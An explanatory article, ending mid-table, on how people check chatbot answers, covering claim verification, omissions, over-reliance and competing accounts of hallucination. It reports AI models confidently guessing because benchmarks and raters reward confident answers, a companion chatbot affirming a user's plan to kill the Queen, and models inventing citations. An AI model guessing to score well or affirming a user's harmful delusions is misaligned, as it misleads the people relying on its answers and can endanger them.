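# How people check AI answers, and what checking the facts leaves out

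## What checking an answer means, and what reasoning alongside it adds

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, or see its answers at the top of their search results. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 54% of people surveyed across six countries had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week. These answers are often correct, but a wrong one usually reads as fluently as a right one, so readers have to tell them apart themselves. They can compare what the answer states with an outside source, such as a document or a colleague. They can also think the question through themselves, which can reveal faults that no comparison of facts would.

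### How a model produces an answer

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. No step in this process checks whether the text is true, and the training doesn't include such a check either. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that the model learns only from examples of fluent language, and that none of the statements in them is labeled true or false.

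The result is very reliable in some respects. Large models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong, because these follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences. But a person's birthday follows no pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed that, in a simplified setting, a model fresh from this first training gets such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that occur exactly once in the text. This holds even if the text contains no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because they appear often in the text.

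Later rounds of training reduce the errors, and a model can also reply that it does not know, but neither rules out errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion. A false or unsupported claim that a model presents with confidence is usually called a hallucination, though researchers disagree about how much the word should cover.

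Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. ChatGPT may do so automatically, including for free users and people who have not signed in, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It turns the question into one or more search queries, goes through the results, and sometimes sends further queries. All Claude plans have had web search since May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025). The retrieved pages become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer, which gives it recent and specific material and lets the answer include links. The model still predicts the wording, so a sentence may claim more than the page supports, and the page itself may be poor. OpenAI warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and tells users to open the source.

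ChatGPT often answers without searching. Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* reports that it searched on 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. The figures come from Semrush, which owns the outlet Goodwin writes for, and are based on American browsing data up to February 2026. Many of the remaining queries were presumably requests to draft or rewrite something, with nothing to look up, so the figures do not show how often ChatGPT answers a factual question without searching. Still, users cannot assume that an answer has sources behind it.

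### An invented example: the reading programme

In an invented case, a school governor asks a chatbot whether her school should buy a certain reading programme. The chatbot answers that in a trial of 4,000 pupils, the scores of those on the programme rose from 50 to 58, and it recommends buying. The trial is real and the answer links to it, but the source shows that it had 400 pupils. The answer also omits that the scores of pupils in the comparison group, who did not use the programme, rose from 50 to 57.

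A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false. The figure of 4,000 is a false claim. Leaving out the comparison group is an omission rather than a claim, because the answer contains no statement about those pupils to correct. If the governor changed 4,000 to 400, every statement in the answer would be true, but it would still leave out the comparison group.

### Why verification starts from the claims

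Verification means testing the claims in an answer against something outside it, such as a source, a test, another person or another model. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026), which presents a questionnaire to measure such thinking, gives similar examples, including consulting experts and checking the references an answer cites. Users seem to mean much the same thing. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), an automated interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses, and 51% described comparing Claude's output with something external. The company had expected to hear mostly about people reading through the output for obvious errors. The participants were volunteers, and most of those who described their habits used AI daily, so the figure can't be generalized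 to the public.

Researchers have turned verification into a procedure that software can carry out. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes one version, in which a program splits an answer into small claims that must each make sense on their own. It retrieves evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia or a web search for instance, labels the claim as supported or not, and combines the labels into a judgement of the whole answer. The program checks only statements that evidence can show to be true or false. The governor's answer contains four: the trial took place, it had 4,000 pupils, the scores began at 50, and they ended at 58. The recommendation to buy is not one of them because it is advice, and no document can settle it the way one can settle a pupil count.

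Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use the term factual precision for the share of claims that hold up:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

The governor's answer scores three out of four. Once she has corrected the pupil count it scores four out of four, with the comparison group still missing. Jafari and colleagues therefore add a measure of completeness, factual recall:

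recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

The reference facts are those a good answer ought to include. In their method, a program gathers documents on the question and extracts facts from them, and a model then rates each fact from 1 to 5, once for its relevance to the question and once for how central it is to the topic. Choosing the facts this way takes a good deal of work and some judgement. Precision can be worked out from the answer and a source, but recall requires deciding beforehand what the answer should include. A governor reading a reply on her phone has no list of those facts unless she makes one.

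Software has the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI "judges", models that read the transcript of a medical consultation alongside the clinical note of it and flag problems in the note. They built 500 pairs of notes, planting a single error in one note of each pair, and recorded how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Chance would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Their explanation is that an omission "leaves no text to point at". Detection of omissions partly recovered when the judge first listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

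Fox works at Composo, an AI-evaluation company. The result concerns machines, and people may well do better. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as plain errors, though physicians know what a clinical note should contain.

### Reasoning alongside a model

Reasoning alongside a model means working through the question yourself while using the model, and judging its inferences, omissions and framing as they appear. Framing is how a question or answer presents a matter, which can make some conclusions seem natural and others easy to miss. A governor who reasons this way starts from the decision and asks what she would need to know before spending the school's money. That probably includes how pupils fared without the programme, and she can then see that the answer leaves this out.

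In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that the lasting difficulty is judging what an AI has highlighted and omitted, which the reader of a summary still has to do even when it contains no factual error. They described hallucinations as "gaps we know how to plug". That now looks optimistic, given that Kalai and colleagues were still finding confident falsehoods in leading models in 2026, but the distinction doesn't depend on it, because a model that never stated a falsehood would still have to select what to include.

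Others separate checking from reasoning slightly differently. Lau and colleagues distinguish verification from what they call reflective judgement, which considers the context of a response, the consequences of accepting it, and whether to revise one's own view. They also count weighing alternative interpretations as verification, while the definitions here count it as reasoning. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study of 9,830 conversations, treats checking facts, questioning the model's reasoning and identifying missing context as three behaviours, any of which a user may show without the others. In a group exercise from Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, people review AI output on a subject they know well and look for what seems right but may be wrong, what is missing, and which assumptions nobody checked.

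Verification and reasoning cannot replace each other. The governor could not have worked out by reasoning that the trial had 400 pupils; she had to open the source. But she could check the answer's three numbers there and still miss the comparison group's scores in the next column. The experienced users in Anthropic's interviews rated their confidence in judging whether output was correct at 3.7 out of 5, and whether it was complete at 3.5. The gap is small and the sample was under a hundred people, but it is in the expected direction. Critical engagement is a convenient name for doing both, and a careful reader moves back and forth between them.

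People can do a lot with an answer without engaging with it critically. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to sort 249,834 conversations with Claude from the spring of 2026 by what the user mainly did with the output. Depending on the stakes of the task, users significantly reworked it in 46% to 60% of conversations and used it unchanged in 13% to 21%. Conversations in which the user mainly took a critical stance and asked for specific changes were rarer, peaking at 18% on tasks of moderate stakes. The classifier could not see what people did after they left the chat, so it will have missed some checking. Even so, reworking is weak evidence of judgement, since a governor may thoroughly rewrite the recommendation in her own words for the school's board without questioning any of it.

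### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Critical engagement matters because it affects which AI advice people accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The governor who takes the figure of 4,000 at face value over-relies. Distrusting every AI answer would prevent that mistake but lead to under-reliance. If the answer had been sound and she had rejected it because a chatbot wrote it, the school might have missed a good programme.

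Some definitions of over-reliance are broader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also includes handing a decision to an AI system when it is inappropriate to do so. Lau and colleagues define over-reliance as depending on AI output more than its accuracy warrants. Under these broader definitions, a person can over-rely on AI and still get the right answer by luck. The narrower definition excludes such cases and is easier to apply when counting over-reliance in an experiment.

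Reliance also differs from trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do. Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring one from the other. The governor may distrust chatbots and still act on the answer because the board meets tonight. A good record of accepting correct answers doesn't show much by itself either. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is nearly always right will have a good record without ever having told good advice from bad. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell them apart.

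To count over-reliance, an experimenter has to know beforehand which answers are wrong. That is simple to arrange when the error is a false figure, such as a pupil count ten times too large, and harder when it is an omission, such as a comparison group that the answer never mentions. Research on people who use these systems therefore needs to find out both how well they catch false claims and what it takes for them to notice that an answer leaves out a fact it should have included.

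## What is called a hallucination

Most people would say that the governor's chatbot hallucinated when it turned a trial of 400 pupils into one of 4,000, but they would agree less about what went wrong. The model may have garbled a page it retrieved, and then the governor can catch the error by opening the link. Or it may have had no information about the trial and produced a plausible number anyway. In that case the link could be made up too, and she would need to find out whether the trial took place. Researchers have offered several accounts of hallucination, and each would lead a reader to look in a different place.

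### From unfaithful text to false text

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern with hallucination in language processing to programs that translated or summarized text. Researchers judged each program's output against the document it was given. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination in this early sense as text unfaithful to the source.

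Researchers later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be verified from the source. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) imagines an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the agency rejected the vaccine would contain an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary of the governor's trial said that the programme's publisher is a charity, and the trial report did not mention the publisher, the addition would be an extrinsic hallucination even if it were true. A summary that accurately repeated a mistake in the report would not contain a hallucination.

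This definition is hard to apply to a chatbot that answers from what it learned in training, because there is no document for the answer to be faithful to. Researchers therefore began comparing answers with the world. Cossio distinguishes faithfulness, meaning adherence to the input, from factuality, meaning correctness. The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" survived, but their meanings shifted. The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, uses "intrinsic" for answers that contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for answers that contradict the training data or external reality. Under these definitions, a true remark about the publisher is not an error.

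Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues collected the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% counted any factual error as a hallucination, however confident the model sounded. Another 35% counted only confident or plausible errors, 21% defined it as text unfaithful to a supplied document, and 4% defined it as text that contradicted itself. A detector that does well under one definition may be catching things that the others would not count, so two published hallucination rates are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

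### Misperception, indifference and confabulation

Hardly anyone argues that a model literally hallucinates, in the sense of perceiving something that isn't there. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) summarizes the objections to the term: a model perceives nothing, so it cannot misperceive; the term attributes human psychology to software; and it makes plain errors sound like an amusing quirk. Still, the metaphor may influence how people try to fix the problem. If a model goes wrong because it has lost touch with reality, the obvious remedy is to connect it to reliable sources.

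The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that "hallucination" misdescribes the output. They proposed calling it "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing through an essay on a book he hasn't read doesn't need to know or care whether his sentences are true, as long as they sound informed.

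Hicks and his colleagues argue that ChatGPT resembles the student whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths. If it has some, they presumably concern producing convincing text, because its designers built it to do that. Either way, ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, which is enough for what they call soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to. They suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT meets this condition too, because its function is to come across as an ordinary conversation partner.

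Their view implies that the same process produces true and false answers. The governor's chatbot was no more aimed at the truth when it gave the pupils' scores correctly than when it gave ten times the actual number of pupils. Finding the rest of an answer correct therefore gives her no reason to check less carefully.

Fisher (2024) partly agrees in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She thinks a model can bullshit, meaning it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but it doesn't have to if it has appropriate guardrails. Gunkel and Coghlan, whose reply Osler discusses, point out that "bullshit" is as much a human metaphor as the word it would replace. They don't object to metaphors, but they find "hallucination" and "confabulation" more apt.

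There is also evidence against the claim that models are completely indifferent to truth. Müller and colleagues cite findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities they assign to answers roughly match how often those answers are right. So something in the model tracks correctness, but this helps a reader only if it shows in the answer. Hicks and his colleagues also held that connecting chatbots to databases and search engines had failed to fix them. That now looks too strong, because the research that Müller and colleagues review finds that retrieving documents measurably reduces hallucinations, though it doesn't remove them. The remedy suggested by the misperception metaphor therefore partly works, even though the metaphor is a poor explanation.

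"Confabulation" is a clinical term for false stories that a person produces to fill a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. Doctors use it to describe some patients with brain damage. The term suits cases where a model has no relevant information and supplies something plausible. Osler recalls *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research and the judge found invented citations and quotations in the brief. "Fabrication" applies to the same cases but has no medical background. Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred it.

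Neither word fits every error. In April 2025 a law firm working for Anthropic used the company's model, Claude, to format legal citations, and Claude introduced mistakes. Claude had been given the correct information, so a gap in memory probably doesn't explain them. A lawyer who checked only that each cited work existed could have missed the mistakes.

### Guessing, and the tests that reward it

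Kalai and his co-authors focus more on why the errors persist than on what to call them. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July (or 7 March, if the month came first), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation has two parts, which correspond to two stages of training. For the stage in which a model learns to predict text, they compare writing a true statement with recognizing one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. A statement that the model rates as likely enough goes in the "valid" pile, and the rest go in the "error" pile. Kalai and his co-authors prove that

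rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting − two correction terms

One correction is small when a question has far more false answers than valid ones. A person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates. The other correction is small when the model is well calibrated, as models usually are after this stage. If nothing in the training text would let a model tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also write false birthdays. The earlier result about facts that occur only once in the training text is a special case of this result.

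Kalai and his co-authors explain the model's failure to say "I don't know" by the tests that developers use to compare and improve models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

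They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions of every test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose probability of being right is *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, and should abstain. Under ordinary marking it would expect 0.8 points and should answer.

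Developers also train models on human ratings, which adds to the pressure from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible invention can then earn a higher reward than an admission of uncertainty.

If guessing is the problem, better incentives should reduce hallucination. But another argument is that hallucination is inevitable whatever developers do. Cossio sets out the proof. A model is defined as a computable function, and the truth as another function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if its output ever differs from the correct one. For any model, it is possible to construct a truth function that differs from the model's output on at least one input at every stage of training. So for every model, there is some set of truths on which it goes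 wrong.

Kalai and his co-authors reply with a simple counterexample. A program that uses a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Both sides can be right because they define the word differently. In the impossibility proof, any output other than the correct one is a hallucination, even "I don't know", whereas Kalai and his co-authors count only plausible falsehoods. The proof also relies on a truth function built to defeat the model, so it does not show how often a chatbot will be wrong about reading programmes. It supports keeping a human check on important answers, but it does not mean that error rates cannot fall a great deal.

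Proponents of the guessing account acknowledge several gaps in it. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although it was not missing any fact. A related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. They attribute the failure to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because models process text in fragments of several letters. Their definition of an error also excludes misunderstandings. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an accurate answer about mobile phones, the answer doesn't count as an error because the prompt didn't specify landlines.

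### False beliefs that user and model produce together

All these accounts place the hallucination in the model's output, but Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, places it in the exchange between user and model. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking and remembering can extend across a person and the tools they rely on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. Some philosophers regard the notebook as part of his memory.

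Osler imagines Otto with a chatbot that stores his past conversations. Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. He sets off across Manhattan to look for it. If the notebook was part of Otto's memory, then so is the chatbot, and he now has a false memory rather than just bad information.

In her other type of case, the user supplies the falsehood. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a companion chatbot, which affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin and called the plan wise. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler suggests that the chatbot's approval may have helped turn a private delusion into action, but she calls this speculation,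 and a single case cannot show it.

Osler also gives a less dramatic example of the same thing, which could happen to anyone. She asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. These suggestions may all be sensible, and a fact-checker may find nothing false in the reply, because the error was in the question. Osler doubts that built-in fact-checking will solve this, because much of what people tell chatbots about their lives isn't recorded anywhere, and some of it is interpretation, such as who was in the wrong when a relationship ended.

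The account depends on a broad use of the word "hallucination". Osler acknowledges this, and allows readers to take her argument as one about delusions, with the word as a provocation. Someone who doesn't think Otto's notebook is part of his mind can also redescribe her cases as ordinary false beliefs that a tool encouraged. The broad definition also makes hallucinations harder to study, since nobody can count false beliefs from chatbot transcripts alone. But her examples show what the other accounts miss, that a person who checks every claim in an answer may never check the premises that went into the question.

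### Sorting errors by asking again

Kim and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to define hallucination in October 2026. They reserve the word for confident wrong answers, where "confident" means only that the model expresses no uncertainty. They exclude "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" because an expression of doubt, unlike a confident error, prompts the reader to check.

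In a survey of 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the audit of 91 papers, in which 23% treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as separate tasks.

Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by whether the model can give the right answer when the question is worded differently. If it can, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a term psychologists use for mistakes like the following. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors where no wording brings out the right answer, probably because the model lacks the information or cannot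 reach it.

The formal rule applies to a particular model and a question *Q* with a known correct answer. Let *c*₀ be the original prompt and *V*(*Q*) a set of test conditions. These combine rewordings that add no hints, different instructions, and different settings for how the software picks each word. If the reply to *c*₀ is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question receives exactly one label, where *c* ranges over *c*₀ and everything in *V*(*Q*):

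- **Semantic illusion:** for at least one *c*, the reply is correct.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** for every *c*, the reply is incorrect, and for at least one *c* it expresses uncertainty.
- **Confabulation:** for every *c*, the reply is incorrect and expresses no uncertainty.

Suppose that the governor's chatbot has no web search and someone asks it how many pupils took part in the reading trial. It replies "4,000", which is wrong. The tester then puts the question in ten other ways, such as "What was the size of the trial?" and "How many children did the researchers include?" The label depends on the replies:

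| Replies to the ten rewordings | Label |
|---|---|
| "4,000" eight times, "400" twice | Semantic illusion |
| "4,000" nine times, "I'm not sure" once | Expressed uncertainty |
| "4,000" seven times, "2,500" three times | Confabulation |

An eleventh rewording might produce "400" and change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion. The reverse cannot happen, because later wrong replies don't cancel a correct one. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the rate of confabulation as an upper limit on the share of answers the model cannot reach. Labels from about ten rewordings agree well with those from the full thirty, at roughly 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

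The rule awkwardly labels questions rather than answers, so the original "4,000" in the second row of the table does not count as a hallucination, even though a governor who asked only once would have received a confident falsehood. The results also depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Many of the "confabulations" were apparently cases where nobody had told the model it could admit ignorance.

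A single correct reply is also only modest evidence that a model knows the answer. The two models in the study answered a typical question in the semantic-illusion group correctly on only 17% and 13% of its rewordings. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't give away the answer, but a model choosing among a few likely answers will sometimes pick the right one by luck.

The distinction does predict which errors existing tools can handle. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on trivia and factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores, on average, to replies that expressed doubt, which are not hallucinations under the new definition. When the testers had invited the model to say it didn't know, these seven methods missed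 half of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. They corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information did better, correcting about a fifth of confabulations.

This result does not seem to follow from the definitions alone. A confabulation is by definition an error that rewording cannot fix, but the methods received only the original question, and the gap also appeared among methods that don't use rewording. Better reasons for caution are that both models are far smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots, that they answered without web search, and that the results differed widely from one method to another.

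The main obstacle for a chatbot user is that applying the rule requires already knowing the correct answer. The governor who asks again and gets "400" knows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which. If she gets "4,000" every time, the model may be right or it may be confabulating.

### What users mean by the word

People who use chatbots know the term and apply it loosely. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with the concept and 68% reported having encountered a hallucination. Another 14% could not tell whether they had, which is reasonable because an undetected error looks like a correct answer. Of those who reported encountering one, 58% said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. One participant's description, "Answers were inconsistent or simply wrong", includes far more than confident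 falsehoods.

Some users blame hallucinations on their own prompts. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analysed 152 comments from 58 students about their encounters with hallucination. Most comments described the errors or the subjects in which they occurred, but 4% blamed prompts that were too long, incomplete or vague.

Müller and colleagues tried to measure what users notice. Their System Hallucination Scale has ten statements, which users rate on a five-point scale. The statements come in positive and negative pairs and cover factual accuracy, source reliability, logical coherence, deceptive presentation, and whether the system responds when the user corrects it. Scores run from −1 to +1, and a higher score means the user found the output more reliable. In their study, 193 people without professional AI experience tried to provoke hallucinations with their own prompts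 and then filled in the scale, producing 386 evaluations.

On average, participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34, traceability of sources at 0.18 and honest presentation at 0.09. They were less satisfied with how the answers presented and supported their claims than with the claims themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a review of app-store complaints that found similar concerns, including invented sources, confident errors and failure to correct a mistake on request.

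These scores record impressions. The researchers did not check whether any answer was true and have not yet compared the scale with an objective measure of error, so a persuasive falsehood with a respectable-looking citation could score very well. They also used a convenience sample, and people looking for faults may judge more harshly than people trying to finish a task. Even so, users seem to want a way to tell from the answer how far they can rely on it, which most technical definitions leave out.

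### What each account implies for checking

The definition introduced earlier, a confident claim that is false or unsupported, is still useful for readers. It follows Kim and colleagues in excluding admitted doubt, and it keeps the older concern with whether a source supports what the answer attributes to it. But it does not cover the governor's missing comparison group. Cossio's version of the intrinsic category comes closest, since it includes summaries that misrepresent a document by omitting crucial details, though it only helps readers who have the document.

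The checks in the table follow from the accounts, though not all of their proponents recommend them in these terms.

| Account of hallucination | Check that it suggests | Faults that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text unfaithful to a source | Compare each claim with the document | Mistakes in the document; answers given without one |
| Misperception | Give the model a reliable source, then see whether the answer matches it | Faulty inference from a sound source |
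| Bullshit, or indifference to truth | Verify important claims however sound the answer seems | Differences in reliability between models and between kinds of question |
| Confabulation or fabrication | Confirm that the people, papers and cases named in the answer exist | Distorted accounts of real things |
| Guessing that tests reward (Kalai and his co-authors) | Look up rare details first; ask the model to answer only above a stated confidence | Misunderstood questions; false premises supplied by the user |
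| False belief produced jointly (Osler) | Examine the premises of the question; ask someone who knows the situation | Ordinary factual errors that the user never comes to believe |
| Confident error, sorted by rewording (Kim and colleagues) | Reword the question, and consult an outside source even if the answer stays the same | Advice and other answers with no single correct version; omissions |
| Unreliability as users perceive it (Müller and colleagues) | Judge the sources, coherence and presentation as well as the facts | Errors that look convincing; omissions that the reader has no reason to suspect |

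## The ways people check an answer, and what each catches

People check AI answers by rereading them, tracing claims to a source, opening the links, running tests, asking an expert, rephrasing the question, or asking a second model. In Anthropic's interviews with 129 course participants, 51% compared Claude's output with something external, and they chose methods that suited their work. People writing code usually ran tests, while those doing research compared sources and sought second opinions. Writers relied on their own knowledge of the subject and on a colleague's careful reading. One in ten of those who checked combined several methods.

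Among the 62 participants who named an obstacle, the most common was not knowing enough about the subject. The company had expected it to be lack of time. Some people without technical training had followed Claude through software projects in which they couldn't tell good code from bad, and one person watched gardening videos to judge Claude's recommendations. Participants rated their confidence in knowing when to verify at 3.9 out of 5. They were less confident that they could judge whether output was correct, and least confident that they could judge whether it was complete.

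All of this comes from volunteers describing their own habits, and only 94 of them finished the interview. Anthropic was studying the use of its own product, Claude, and the automated interviewer also ran on Claude. The interviews are a good source of checking methods, but they don't measure how many errors each method catches.

### Reading for obvious errors

The quickest check is to read the answer and ask whether it makes sense. The reader looks for figures that don't add up, contradictions, and anything that conflicts with what she already knows. The school governor would notice if the chatbot had written that scores "rose" from 58 to 50, but she would have no reason to question a trial of 4,000 pupils, because trials of that size exist.

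A specific detail can make a false statement more convincing. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recalls that when he asked Claude to summarize a paper, it wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was about using poetry workshops to talk to community groups about environmental change. The researchers had not measured memory, and the figure appeared nowhere in the paper. Illingworth recognized the error because he had co-written the paper, and he thinks he could not have spotted it from the summary alone.

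Checking that an answer addresses the question also doesn't show that it is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 legal questions. They scored written answers separately for relevance to the question and for factual correctness, and the two scores were negatively correlated (−0.46). No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on these answers. A reader without legal training would have seen mostly replies that addressed the question.

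### Tracing a claim to its source

Illingworth now asks for the original source of every number and every statement he intends to repeat. He tells the model to give the title, author, year and link, and to quote the exact sentence that supports the claim. He also tells it to flag where it presented a correlation as a cause, and to mark as unverified anything it cannot source. Then he opens the source and finds the sentence himself. He estimates that checking a figure takes two minutes and reading around it takes perhaps ten.

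The last step matters most because a model can invent both a source and a quotation from it. Illingworth says that invented references have almost stopped in his own use. He now sees summaries that overstate what a real source supports, which a reader can catch only by comparing the two. After missing an error, some of Anthropic's participants began requiring Claude to quote its source text before offering any analysis.

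The governor can find the correct number of pupils in the trial report and stop there. Spending the ten minutes reading around is more likely to turn up the missing comparison group.

Glancing at search results is a poor way to check an answer. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, showed fifteen young adults 30 true-or-false answers about Alzheimer's disease from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Two of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants first judged each answer alone, and later judged it beside ten clickable search results. With the search results, they accepted 77% of the correct answers, up from 70%, but they also accepted an average of 1.47 of the two wrong ones, up from 1.0. The time per answer rose from 39 to 82 seconds.

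The increase in accepted errors fell just short of statistical significance, and two wrong answers are a very small sample. But participants who gathered information more deeply rejected more of the wrong answers, while those who inspected the results superficially tended to accept too much. In this small group, search results mostly reduced under-reliance, and they reduced over-reliance only for people who followed them up.

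### Opening the model's citations

When an answer comes with links, the model has already proposed a source for each claim. The reader still has to open the page, find the relevant passage, compare it with the claim, and decide whether to trust the page. Researchers call the match between a claim and its cited source "grounding" and have measured it on a large scale.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. A model split these into claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

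In one summary, Google described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. According to a page cited in that summary, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Anyone who opened the page could have caught the error, but the summary itself contained no sign of it.

The 11% figure is the share of individual claims that lacked support. Each summary contained about thirteen claims on average, so only 42% of the summaries had support for every claim. The figure measures support rather than truth, so an unsupported claim may be correct. Some of the failures probably come from the method. Xu and colleagues could not collect posts and videos from social media, and the rate would fall to about 5.3% if those supported every claim they might have supported. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check. However, two people who reviewed a sample of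 the checking model's verdicts found no claim that it had wrongly called unsupported.

A citation can support a claim and still come from an unreliable source. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured both support and source credibility. In the second half of 2025, they gave four assistants 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They rated the cited websites with an existing database of media credibility and used a model to judge whether the citations supported the answers.

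| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Claims that the cited sources supported |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75% | 83% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71% | 85% |

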